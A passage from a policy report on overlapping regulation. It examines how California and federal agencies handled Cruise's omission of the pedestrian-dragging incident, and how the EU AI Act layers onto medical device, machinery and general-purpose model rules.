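| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Meeting at 11:30 am, mostly online, with connection problems | No | 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 pm | No | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Video call at 3:30 pm, with no connection problems | Yes, after the officials asked | Watched it repeatedly during the call |

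On the NHTSA call, an engineer played the video over a home internet connection that kept failing, and the officials did not see the dragging. They had already asked for a copy of the video, which Cruise uploaded that afternoon. An hour later Cruise filed its one-day report, which left the dragging out. The paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging, but the senior lawyer who approved it had discussed the dragging that morning. The ten-day report repeated the omission. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for the change.

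Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what happened at their meeting. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full video, although the picture had frozen at times, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not settle the dispute. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, but that the officials may well have been unable to see the end. The firm also considered the dispute irrelevant, because Cruise should have told the officials about the dragging in words.

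At first, the CPUC received only a phone call from Cruise. In a sworn declaration filed by the CPUC (2023), the analyst who took the call said that Cruise had described the car as stopping immediately and had not offered a video. The Cruise employee recalled offering one, and an internal comment from 10 October supports that account. The CPUC asked for video on 5 October and gave the company 14 days to reply. Cruise took all 14 days, and its written answer mentioned the pullover but not the dragging.

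The city officials saw the video clearly, noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and immediately asked about it. Cruise staff had again not mentioned this, so the working connection probably made a difference. But the fire department had also lifted the car to free her, which gave the officials more reason to look closely at how she had ended up under it.

### Suspension, recall and fines

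The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It said it suspended the deployment permit because the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the agencies had decided separately, although the CPUC's permission would have lapsed anyway.

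Later penalties came from several directions.

| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NHTSA | Cruise recalled 950 automated driving systems so that cars would stay still after a crash like this one |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 and new collision reports |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

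The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and Cruise separately paid the injured pedestrian $8 million.

All $2.1 million in fines were for what Cruise reported, not for how its car drove. NHTSA based its *Consent Order* on the description missing from the one-day and ten-day reports. The order requires Cruise to report regularly on mileage, software updates, traffic violations and the company's own safety benchmarks. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

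The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, and pointed out that Cruise had given NHTSA the full video the same day. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

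That admission concerns the written report and doesn't show that the connection problems were staged. The prosecutors attributed the failed video on the NHTSA call to technical difficulties. But the admission is a reason to treat the law firm's conclusion cautiously, as is the fact that the firm was investigating its own client. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, adds that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes almost nothing about Cruise's conversations with General Motors.

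### Whether the agencies could have prevented the crash

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision, which no regulator of robotaxis could have prevented. Koopman argues that the robotaxi could still have avoided hitting the woman, and identifies several failures in how it responded:

- It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time.
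- The software tracked her and the Nissan on paths that could lead to a collision, but did not consider that they might collide.
- She entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet in front of it. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact entirely, but the car did not send a braking command for another half a second.
- It pulled over without waiting for the remote staff, who connected when it was already moving.

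Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired, found no hardware or software fault. The car had instead misinterpreted the scene, which is the kind of failure ISO 21448 covers.

The three regimes offered few chances to find such weaknesses beforehand. NHTSA's reporting order applies only after a crash, and the CPUC's permission depended on the DMV's, so the DMV mainly decided whether the cars could drive without a person inside. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) complains that San Francisco had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before allowing the expansion.

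NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), sent eight weeks after the crash, asked how the software worked out what it had hit and how it chose its next move. If an agency had required tests of those abilities before granting a permit, it might have found the weakness. Koopman thinks that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. Requiring those tests or keeping safety drivers longer would have strengthened the DMV's existing regime without adding another.

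Outside pressure may have contributed to the pullover. DMV rules require a driverless car in trouble to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe, controlled stop, though Koopman notes that this does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Critics had attacked Cruise for cars that stopped in the street and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this could have encouraged the company to make its cars move aside immediately. This is conjecture, but pressure over one problem could plausibly have made another worse.

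The DMV's August order to halve the fleet is the best evidence that overlap reduced risk. It came just after the CPUC allowed an expansion, and fewer cars on the road should mean fewer crashes, though nobody has estimated how many the order prevented.

### How the dragging came to light

The DMV wrote that it learned of the car's second movement only from another government agency, which its spokesperson told CalMatters was NHTSA. By 10 October the DMV was asking Cruise for footage that continued until police told the company to disable the car. The next day, CPUC staff learned in a meeting with the DMV that it was trying to get a longer video. Information from one agency therefore reached the other two.

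This is good evidence that overlap worked as a cross-check, but the check depended on NHTSA getting the recording. The three briefings were not independent, because Cruise controlled all of them and its staff left out the dragging each time. NHTSA found out about it when its staff watched the recording they had requested.

The agencies also seem to have assumed at first that Cruise had told them everything important. At the end of the NHTSA call, officials thanked the company and remarked that the video was "worth 1000 words", although they had not seen the end of it. The DMV did not demand the full recording for a week. The CPUC later complained that Cruise had misled it by misleading the DMV, which shows how one regime's mistake can spread to another. But none of the records show an agency doing less because it expected another to investigate, so the case is weaker evidence for the social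 shirking that Sagan described among guards.

The dragging would probably have come out even if regulators hadn't shared information. Forbes reported it on 6 October, citing Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. That was three days after city officials watched the full video and four days before the DMV's request. Bystanders had also filmed the scene. Overlap between regulators may have brought the facts to the DMV sooner or made them harder for Cruise to dispute, but the sources don't give the date of the DMV's conversation with NHTSA.

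The delay mattered for safety. On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to take the company's cars off the road until they had a fix, but executives decided against it. The DMV did not stop the cars in San Francisco for another three weeks, although NHTSA had held the full video since the first afternoon. The DMV learned about the dragging through a discussion, whereas state and federal bank examiners routinely work from each other's reports.

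The written reports also proved more useful than the briefings. Officials and Cruise staff could keep disputing what had appeared on screen in the briefings, but NHTSA had asked for a description of events after the crash and had two written reports that omitted it. Requiring the same report for the state agencies would have taken Cruise little extra work and given those agencies the same grounds for action.

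Some of the later measures addressed these gaps. Before considering whether to restore Cruise's permits, the DMV demanded everything the company had given NHTSA for its investigation. Under the CPUC settlement, Cruise had to send its California collision reports to both the commission and NHTSA. Sharing files would have revealed the dragging sooner, because Cruise's video was complete. If a company cut the recording before sending it, all three agencies would have the same gap, and they would need evidence from people such as the firefighters who lifted the car.

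## The EU AI Act on top of product safety law

Cruise's three regulators each had their own powers and paperwork. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds requirements to products already covered by a safety law, but it mostly leaves the check before sale to the assessor that already examines the product. The maker of the lung cancer software would answer more questions from the same notified body. In 2026 EU legislators argued over whether to keep this overlap, and they ended it for factory machines but kept it for medical devices.

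### How a product becomes high-risk

The Act places its most extensive requirements on high-risk AI systems. Most of these fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and some fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a hospital.

Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as judging loan applications. For AI in regulated products, Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

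- It is a product under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The lung cancer software is a medical device in its own right. A notified body must assess it whether it is in class IIa or IIb, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk, and only those that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some class I devices, can fall outside the category. A device's class under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) therefore decides whether the AI Act's requirements apply too. If a manufacturer wrongly puts its software in class I, it avoids both the notified body's assessment and the AI Act's requirements.

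The definition of a safety component matters for AI inside a larger product. Under amendments made in 2026, AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. In a ventilator, an AI feature that raises an alarm when a patient stops breathing would be a safety component, but one that arranges the menus for each nurse normally would not.

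Products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, must meet both the AI Act and their own safety law. Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that only Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing provisions generally apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. AI requirements apply to these products when the Commission writes those requirements into the sector's own rules. For aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account", which leaves it some freedom over how closely to follow them.

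### What the AI Act adds for a medical device

The table compares the main requirements for the lung cancer software.

| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to patients and users | Do the same, and include risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination | Repeats for health, differs in aim for rights |
| Data | Clinical data must show that the device is safe and works | Training and test data must also meet quality criteria, with checks for bias | Largely new |
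| Technical documentation | Describe the design, risks and tests | Describe much the same, plus the AI model and its data | Mostly repeats |
| Human oversight | Design the device to reduce user error and explain its use | Let the user understand, override or stop the system | Partly new |
| Logging | No general duty to record events during use | Record events automatically so that people can trace problems | New |
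| Accuracy and robustness | Show that the device performs as intended | Choose and declare accuracy measures, and withstand errors and unusual inputs | Mostly repeats, with more detail |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the software from unauthorised access | Do the same, and guard against attacks on AI such as poisoned training data | Repeats, with additions |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect experience and report serious harm to health | Collect experience and report breaches of fundamental-rights law | Repeats for the plan, differs in aim for reports |

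The AI Act and product law overlap heavily in several rows of the table, so the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council regulation that amended the Act, is too strong when it states that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". The same regulation lets the Commission switch off AI requirements that product law already covers.

The AI Act's data requirements are its most promising addition for safety. Suppose a study of the lung cancer software covers 800 men and 200 women, all with tumours. The software finds 92% of the men's tumours and 72% of the women's, or 88% overall. A clinical evaluation that reported only the total could make the software look adequate even though it missed 56 of the women's tumours. A careful notified body could ask for separate results under the MDR, but the AI Act explicitly requires a search for bias.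 The same search might reveal that the training data had no scans from older X-ray machines.

Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as patients' ethnic origin, which EU privacy law restricts. The amended AI Act lets providers use it for this purpose if no other data will do. They must not share the data with other parties and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. This removes a conflict between two regimes, but it may weaken outside checks of the bias test. If a notified body counts as another party, it will have to rely on the manufacturer's account of the results instead of rerunning the test.

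Logging could produce evidence that did not exist when the notified body approved the software. If the log records which type of machine took each scan, a hospital that later finds several missed tumours can check whether the scans came from the same type of machine. The manufacturer still decides much of what the log contains, so the log may omit details needed for such a check.

The Act lets a manufacturer build the AI requirements into its existing risk and quality systems, so it doesn't need two complete sets of files. Taylor Wessing advises device makers to do this instead of creating "a parallel compliance silo". The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two laws.

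For a device, then, the AI Act mainly adds information to the file that one assessor reads. In the earlier arithmetic, one assessor caught 42% of defects when 30% of them were missing from the file. If the data requirements cut that share to 15%, the same assessor would catch 51%. Two independent assessors reading the old file would catch more than that, but the most that any number of assessors could catch would rise from 70% to 85% with the new file. Nobody knows how many hidden defects the new requirements will expose.

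### The dispute over the two lists

The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to regulated products from 2 August 2027, but the technical standards meant to explain them were late. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) counted about 35 standards in preparation and found that voting on many of them was forecast for mid-2026 or later. In *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI website, they estimated that implementing a single standard takes 6 to 12 months.

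In late 2025, the Commission proposed two different ways of applying the AI Act to medical devices. Its Digital Omnibus on AI would keep the Act's requirements for devices but delay them until standards and guidance were ready. Its reform of the device rules, published in December, would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) preferred to end the overlap at once. Their compromise amendments to the omnibus would have abolished Section A and moved medical devices to Section B, according to *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Health Action International. By 20 March, MEPs had voted to delay and simplify the Act's rules for medical devices (Underwood, *MEPs Vote To Delay And Simplify AI Act Rules For Medical Devices*, 2026).

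Manufacturers supported the move. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gave the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety throughout the product's life and monitor the product after sale. MedTech Europe argued that a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". It made the same point about glucose monitors, where the risk from the AI cannot be separated from the risk of the device.

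This argument is convincing for much of the risk file and the technical documentation, but less so for logging and checks on training data, which device law does not spell out. The two regimes are also less separate than it implies, because a notified body can assess the AI requirements within the device procedure. Manufacturers' experience still gives the argument some support. Kilian and colleagues, whose study included interviews with 23 organisations, found that even experienced healthcare companies had trouble fitting the two laws together.

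Health Action International objected that devices in Section B would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk obligations. It did not think copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would solve this problem. The case for keeping both laws is strongest where their aims differ. A notified body for medical devices knows how to judge whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but unequal treatment of patients may get less attention if only device law applies.

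The Council of the EU also wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and it largely prevailed in the deal of 7 May 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that industrial AI got an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany, while medical devices did not. The available accounts attribute this difference to politics and give no evidence that double regulation protects patients better than it protects factory workers.

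### Machinery in the final text

The omnibus became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B, but machines with AI will still face requirements modelled on the AI Act. The Commission must add these to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management and monitoring after sale.

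This instruction is stronger than the one for aviation. The machinery rules must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

If the Commission follows the instruction closely, machines and medical devices will face similar AI requirements, and the main difference will be who can examine the product and enforce the rules. The AI Act's provisions on enforcement and fines will apply to devices but not to machines, which their existing authorities will oversee. Under Article 77, bodies that enforce laws against discrimination and other rights violations can also get a provider's documents from the authority that supervises AI systems, and the two must share information and help each other. This article does not apply to machines in Section B, although rights bodies may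 have powers under other laws.

The remaining overlap for devices gives more authorities a reason to examine them. The regulators in the Cruise case learned what had happened partly by talking to one another, and Article 77 requires such cooperation. But the authorities will often rely on the same evidence.

For devices and the other products left in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. AI systems of a type and model already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the requirements, unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged.

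The exemption spares manufacturers from redoing paperwork for products that already work. It also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off improvements afterwards. If the maker of the lung cancer software retrained the model in 2029 on scans from older machines, the whole AI Act might apply to it. A manufacturer short of money might leave the fault in place and warn hospitals in the instructions instead.

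### Ways to cut the duplication

Parliament and the Council added a power for the Commission to limit duplicate requirements for products in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI systems and requirements the power covers. It can limit a requirement only if the product's own law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council can each block a decision within three months, or six if they extend the period.

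The power covers risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. For medical devices, documentation and the health part of risk management look like the easiest candidates. Logging is a poor candidate because device law has no equivalent. The power does not extend to the AI Act's article on monitoring after sale, so manufacturers will have to merge the two monitoring plans to handle that overlap.

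Switching off requirements one at a time should do less damage than moving a whole product category, since the Commission has to show what replaces each one. But it leaves manufacturers unsure which requirements will apply. A company that starts preparing in early 2027 might build a process that the Commission declares unnecessary that summer, while one that waits will have a year to meet all the remaining requirements.

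The single application is for notified bodies, not manufacturers. A body that checks medical devices also needs authorisation to check AI, and it will be able to apply for both together and be assessed once if the product law provides for this. A body already authorised under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

Each notified body must also state which kinds of AI it can assess. The regulation has separate codes for image processing, text processing and generative AI. For the lung cancer software, the notified body would need the codes for medical devices and image processing. If national authorities test these claims seriously, the AI Act could improve the existing assessor's knowledge, which may help more than adding a second assessor with the same training.

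Notified bodies that already work under product laws can, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months after the regulation took effect. That period ends in early 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to devices. Bodies without full authorisation by then would be unable to do these assessments just as demand rises.

If a high-risk AI system meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components, authorities must treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A maker of connected toys could therefore demonstrate cybersecurity once for both laws. Medical device makers will benefit little, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). They will have to rely on the Commission using its power to limit duplicate requirements.

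The Commission must also ask Europe's standards organisations for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti, 2026) proposes that general AI standards set out the process and the evidence, while versions for each sector set the pass marks. A general standard might require accuracy figures for each type of X-ray machine, and a medical version might say how much accuracy may differ between machines. This would save work without removing a check and give assessors more definite requirements to enforce. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they did not know what evidence of robustness or lack of bias would be enough.

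### Industry's €600,000 figure

The best-known estimate of the cost of double compliance comes from DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry trade association. When legislators agreed to move machinery, it said the change would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year (*AI omnibus*, DIGITALEUROPE, 2026).

The number comes from the study by Kilian and colleagues. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by DIGITALEUROPE's director general, shows how the association arrived at it.

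| Part of the €600,000 | What the study reports | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| €300,000 to operate | €200,000 to €300,000 a year | Companies in legal technology |
| €200,000 for certification | More than €200,000 | One medical technology company |
| €100,000 for staff | About €100,000 a year, plus 10–20% of managers' time | AI providers, expecting future costs |

DIGITALEUROPE calculated its total by adding up estimates from different companies, using the top of the range for legal technology. If the companies' annual costs already included staff, the total includes staff costs twice. None of the three estimates is identified as coming from a machinery manufacturer.

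The estimates also cover the whole expected cost of complying with the AI Act, not only the part that duplicates machinery law. A machine builder in Section B will still have to manage AI risks, test its data and keep logs under the new machinery rules. The move should therefore save less than €600,000, and may save much less if the new rules closely match the AI Act.

Other estimates are lower. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the low end of the cost for a 50-person company at €320,000, a figure from a 2021 study for the Commission, followed by up to €150,000 a year. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the Commission's estimate that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of investment in high-risk AI, or €120,000 to €200,000 on an investment of €2 million, and says the cost could be higher. For comparison, manufacturers reported an average cost of about €386,000 for a product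 certificate under the MDR.

All these figures are forecasts made before the standards were finished. None of them separates spending that finds faults from spending that only describes the product. Companies that already comply with the MDR should find the AI Act easier than companies new to regulation do. Kilian and colleagues found signs of this in their interviews, although small companies struggled in every sector.

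In an example from Bonefeld-Dahl, animals kept setting off the light barriers that stop a manufacturer's machines when something enters a danger zone, which halted production at night. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but gave up after looking at the AI Act's requirements. DIGITALEUROPE presents this as a loss to innovation, and it may have been one. But the old barrier stopped the machine for anything, whereas the camera would keep it running whenever it detected no one. A person it missed could lose a hand or be killed, and the Act's tests of accuracy and data would have checked for that failure.

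Bonefeld-Dahl also argues that there have been no "red flags" in these industries. American manufacturers have recalled AI medical devices, but this is not evidence that the AI Act's requirements would have prevented the recalls. Neither side has evidence of how many accidents the additional requirements would prevent.

### The reform of the device rules

The argument about medical devices continues in the reform of the MDR. According to its full title in a Council of the EU document, the proposal would also amend the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I. MedTech Europe calls the reform the critical means of settling what the omnibus left unresolved, and wants device law to contain all the AI requirements, with no second conformity assessment.

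*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (Redacción Médica, 25 November 2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the reform in December, not in early 2027 as the Council's earlier paper had said. Member governments would still have to agree, and only months ago they insisted on keeping both laws.

According to the Council of the EU, the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the reform because it reasoned that the key features of the existing law would stay the same. That is hard to accept for the AI provisions, because the choice of law affects which authorities can examine a diagnostic program. If legislators copy the machinery model, with a firm duty to reflect the AI Act's requirements by a fixed date, only some of the outside scrutiny may be lost. If they choose wording like aviation's, the logging and data requirements could arrive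 late or weakened.

### Comparing machines with medical devices

Unless the reform changes the rules first, machines and medical devices will follow different routes from August 2028. Researchers could use this difference to test whether applying the AI Act directly improves safety. Changes in each sector's accidents over time would be more informative than a simple count, because a robot arm and a diagnostic program injure people in different ways and at different rates.

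Lifts would be a closer comparison for machines than medical devices are, because lifts stay in Section A and can use similar AI. Suppose testers buy cameras that stop factory machines when a hand comes too close and cameras that keep lift doors from closing on passengers, and run both on their own images before and after the deadline. If the share of people missed falls from 4% to 3% for the machine cameras and from 5% to 3% for the lift cameras, the lift cameras have improved by one percentage point more. That extra point would be an estimate of what the second law added, provided both kinds of camera would otherwise have improved equally.

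A study of this kind would not rely on recalls or incident reports, but it would have to account for the exemption for older products. Companies with weak evidence have the most reason to launch before August 2028, which would make the earlier products look worse and the AI Act look more effective than it is. Testers could reduce this problem by buying products in 2027, before the rush to launch, and following the same models after the deadline.

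## A general-purpose AI model inside medical software

The maker of the lung cancer software trained its own model, so it can tell its notified body which scans it used. A firm can instead build on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and which its developer supplies for many products. The AI Act regulates these models separately from the products that contain them. Building a medical device on one therefore adds another set of duties, which apply to the model's developer and have a different supervisor.

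Suppose a small firm sells software that drafts radiology findings. The software sends a chest X-ray and written instructions to a large model run by another company. The model returns a paragraph describing, for example, fluid around the left lung and no sign of a collapsed lung. A radiologist looks at the X-ray, corrects the paragraph and signs it. The firm has trained the model further (fine-tuned it) on old X-rays and reports, but it has not seen most of the data used to train the original model.

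The software informs diagnosis by interpreting the image, so it needs a notified body's assessment under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and is high-risk under the AI Act.

### From the model to the hospital

| Organisation | Role under the AI Act | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform the companies that build on it | Since August 2025 |
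| Device maker | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Show that the finished software meets the AI requirements, as well as device law | AI requirements from August 2028, device law already |
| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, supervise the software and report problems | From August 2028 |

According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on model providers' obligations, a company that puts its own model into its own product has both sets of duties. In the radiology example, the companies are separate, so the device maker has to prove things about a product whose most important part belongs to another company.

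Under the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a hospital must assign trained people to oversee the software and must suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. If the hospital controls which images go in, it must ensure that they suit the software's purpose, which should discourage it from sending scans from unsupported machines. It must also keep the software's logs for at least six months. A missed tumour can take longer than that to come to light, so a hospital that deletes the logs after six months may no longer have them when they are needed.

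### What the model provider owes

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties:

- They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering training, testing and the results of evaluations.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
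- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to a model that its developer releases openly under a free licence, unless the model has "systemic risk". This label covers the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

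Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

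The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, getting access to a model to test it, and ordering a provider to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These strong powers have mostly been used to address systemic risks rather than to check medical accuracy. According to a European Commission page for companies, the AI Office's talks with providers concern how they assess and reduce those risks. A model that misses one collapsed lung in ten could do serious harm in radiology without raising any concern in those talks.

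### What reaches the device maker

Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information that a model provider must give to companies that build on its model. This includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product it can go into, its acceptable-use policy, its size and design, and the type and origin of its training data.

The code of practice combines this list and the longer one for authorities into a single form. Each entry is marked for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Authorities see their entries only if the AI Office requests them.

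| Entry in the form | Device maker | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the provider intends or restricts | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of product the model suits or does not suit | Yes | Yes |
| Types and broad sources of data, as boxes to tick | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned and prepared the data | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages the data cover | No | Yes |
| Steps taken against bias in the data | No | Yes |
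| How the provider trained the model, and why | No | Yes |
| Amount of computation used in training | No | Yes |

The entries the device maker receives are useful in one respect. If the provider states that its model should not go into diagnostic products, the firm learns this before it spends a year building one. The information about data is much less detailed. The device maker may learn that the provider used "publicly available datasets" and web pages, but not whether any of them contained X-rays.

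The form has no entry for test results. Article 53 includes evaluation results in the authorities' file, but the Act's detailed list requires them only for models with systemic risk, and the code covers those models in a separate chapter on safety and security. Even those evaluations would not replace a test on chest X-rays.

A device maker can ask the model's provider for more information. Providers that signed the code promise to answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if the device maker needs the information to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. The device maker could ask, for example, whether the model was trained on a particular public collection of chest X-rays. But the promise is subject to trade secret protection, so a provider may have grounds to refuse.

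The notified body does not receive the form, so it sees only what the device maker chooses or is able to pass on. The national authority that might investigate the device after an accident can get the fuller version through the AI Office. The notified body therefore has the least access to information about the model, even though it has the best chance of stopping an unsafe product before sale.

Device makers will gain a stronger right in August 2028. Under amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, a device maker and its model provider must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the device maker needs to comply fully with the Act. A good agreement could require the provider to give notice of updates, disclose known weaknesses and keep an old version running.

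Much will depend on bargaining power, since a small firm may be one of thousands of customers and have to accept standard terms. The duty also covers openly released general-purpose models, although their developers usually owe no documentation under Article 53. It is hard to see how a written agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

### What the device maker has to prove

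The device maker has to show in its file that the finished software is safe and works for its intended patients. To do this, it runs the software on X-rays whose correct findings are known, counts the errors, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The US recall studies found that devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, but could not show that testing would have prevented them.

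A drafting program can fail in more ways than a program that only marks suspicious areas. It can omit a finding, invent one, put one on the wrong side of the body, or describe one so vaguely that the treating doctor does nothing. A single accuracy figure would hide these differences, because inventing a harmless scar and omitting a collapsed lung would each count as one error.

The device maker also has to test the software together with a radiologist, since the radiologist is the main safeguard. Suppose that radiologists working alone miss 10% of serious findings and the software also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If radiologists read the software's draft first and notice only half of what it leaves out, the two together will miss 5%. The difference depends on how radiologists react to the draft, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

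The Act's data requirements are harder to apply. High-risk systems that involve training a model must use training data that meet certain quality criteria, while systems that don't involve training must meet those criteria only for test data. A firm that only writes instructions for another company's model could argue that it has trained nothing. A notified body could reply that the software depends on a trained model, so the model's training data matter. The wording allows both readings. The stricter reading would require the device maker to vouch for data that the standard form does not describe.

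### What neither file contains

The model provider documents a model that can do thousands of things, and the device maker documents one use of it. Some of the facts that matter most to patients can be missing from both files.

Public collections of X-rays with reports are convenient for testing, but a model trained on large amounts of public data may already have learned from them. Suppose the device maker tests the software on 1,000 X-rays with serious findings, and the model was trained on 400 of them. If it gets 98% of those right and 80% of the others, the overall result is 87.2%. At a hospital whose X-rays are all new to the model, the result would be 80%.

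The device maker can solve this problem without the model provider's help by testing on recent X-rays that no hospital has published. The notified body can also ask for such a test.

Gaps in the training data are harder to find. If the data contained few X-rays of children, or few from the portable machines used in intensive care, the model might describe these images badly. The device maker would discover this only if it thought to test such images. The description of what the data cover might have helped it decide what to test, but that description goes only to authorities, and its recommended length is 200 words for the model's entire training data.

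The third gap is how the model behaves when the surrounding software changes. The same model may write a cautious report or a confident one depending on its instructions, the image resolution and how the software divides up the task. The model provider has no reason to test the device maker's combination of these. If the device maker tests only the version it first built, no file covers the version hospitals use a year later.

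### When the model changes

Conventional medical software stays the same until its manufacturer changes it, but software that calls another company's model over the internet can change without the manufacturer's involvement.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

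The radiology firm is far below this limit. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which are the sample entries in the code's form. The firm fine-tunes it on a million X-rays with their reports. If each pair counts as 1,000 tokens and the firm goes through them three times, it trains on 3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the original amount. Computation grows roughly in line with the amount of data, so the fine-tuning would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations. The limit would be 8 × 10²⁴, more than 1,600 times as much.

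The device maker usually doesn't know how much computation the original model took, because that figure on the form goes only to authorities. If the firm can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The firm's computation is below both. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

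Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life, never as a new model. The provider has to update its documents but does not have to start the compliance process again.

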